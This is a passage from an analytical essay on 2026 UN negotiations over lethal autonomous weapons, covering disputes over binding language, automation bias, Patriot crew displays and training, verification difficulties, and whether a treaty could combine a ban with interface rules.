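The UN expert group's 2023 report already called for adequate training for operators, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. By September 2026, governments were mostly arguing about how firm such language should be.

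In a United Nations transcript of the 2 September session, Ukraine's delegate asked to replace "should" with "must" in the provisions on bias. The British delegate wanted training to focus particularly on the people who operate the weapons, and wanted a system's behavior to be explainable to those who decide on its development and use. She also supported an American change to a paragraph on accountability because she thought it clarified how accountability relates to automation bias. Australia and Mexico wanted tests to include realistic simulations, but Britain wanted simulations only when necessary. This disagreement is important for a weapon like Patriot because a simulated battle is one of the few places where a crew can encounter the computer's rare mistakes.

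The experts adopted their final report by consensus that week. According to Human Rights Watch, the report affirmed the need for human control and judgment but left out all references to design and development. It also left out predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. The organization blames Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening the text, but does not say which government insisted on which cut.

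Anyone worried about design-induced error should most regret losing coverage of design and development. In a briefing on how armed forces buy military AI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute identified procurement as the stage at which governments specify how people and machines will interact, according to the UN disarmament office's page on the talks (UNODA, 2026). A rule that applies only once a weapon is in use comes after most of those decisions.

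The report also had little legal force. Türkiye's delegate said that it created no new obligations and that its references to human control set no standard beyond existing law.

By then, 76 states supported negotiating a binding treaty. They included 70 of the convention's 128 parties, or about 55 percent, but the convention works by consensus, so one state can block a decision.

The parties met again in November for their Seventh Review Conference. Løvold (2026) describes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* how a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 was weakened over five days. A clear majority supported it early in the week. By Thursday evening, its main terms were in square brackets, which mark disputed wording. On Friday the protocol became a "framework protocol", and later an instrument with both binding and non-binding parts.

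At about 2:00 on Saturday morning, delegates were considering a text to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3:30 both phrases had been removed, and the parties agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" whose content and legal status remain undecided.

Løvold favors a treaty and concludes that states wanting one will have to pursue it elsewhere. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) likewise attributes the outcome to American and Russian opposition.

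Strict rules on displays and training are no closer to becoming binding international law than a ban on autonomous weapons is. The United States has such rules for its own weapons in Directive 3000.09, but it can change or waive them by itself.

### Could states check one another's interfaces?

Inspectors can count missiles and launchers but would find it much harder to check how a crew and a computer work together. They would have to see the displays, watch crews handle difficult cases and repeat the tests after each important software update. Few governments would allow this. Türkiye's delegate said in September that nothing in the experts' report should require states to share source code, training data or proprietary technology.

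Secrecy has a military purpose as well as a commercial one. An enemy who learned that a system tends to label certain flight paths as friendly could send missiles along them. The information that would best reassure other governments might also be the most useful for defeating the weapon.

A ban on weapons without human control would be just as hard to verify. A launcher looks the same whether it needs approval to fire or fires by itself, and on Patriot the difference is a mode setting. Inspectors might confirm that a crew was present, but not that the crew could have stopped a mistaken launch, so the difficulty of verification is a poor reason to prefer either kind of rule.

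Some interface rules might work without inspectors, because an armed force that shoots down its own jets has good reason to improve its displays. This incentive is weaker when the likely victims are foreign airline passengers, and it did not stop the Army from neglecting Patriot's known errors for years. Allies have a better chance of checking, because a government whose pilots will fly near another country's missiles can ask to see test results first and keep its aircraft away if the results don't satisfy it.

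States would find it easier to share evidence after an accident than before one. The December draft would require states to have effective ways of investigating incidents that may have been unlawful, but the investigations would be internal. A stronger rule could require each state to preserve its recordings and show them to the victims' governments. Canada would have learned much more about Flight 752 if Iran had been bound by such a rule and obeyed it.

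### Both at once

A treaty could combine a ban with interface rules by forbidding weapons that nobody can supervise and requiring tested displays and crews for all others. The expert group's text combined prohibitions on some weapons with regulations for the rest, which the Swiss delegate called a "two-tier approach".

Each kind of rule also closes a loophole in the other. With only a ban, a government could put a poorly trained soldier in front of a confusing screen and declare the weapon supervised. Interface rules alone would not stop it from using a weapon with an excellent display in conditions that leave no time to read the display.

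Supporters of a ban have some reason to be wary of combining it with interface rules. Official approval of an interface could make a highly automated weapon seem acceptable, and governments might agree to the easier rules and then lose interest in the harder ones. Supporters of interface rules could reply that the talks have lasted more than a decade and that crews need better equipment now. Armed forces can improve their displays and training while treaty negotiations continue.

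Neither kind of rule would clearly have covered the Minab strike. People put the school on the target list and ordered the attack, and a Tomahawk flying to coordinates people chose does not select its target. Sari argues that the UN definition is loose enough to include a sensor or program that feeds information to an autonomous weapon. A program that feeds information to officers would still fall outside it, even if they have as little time to question the program as a Patriot crew has.
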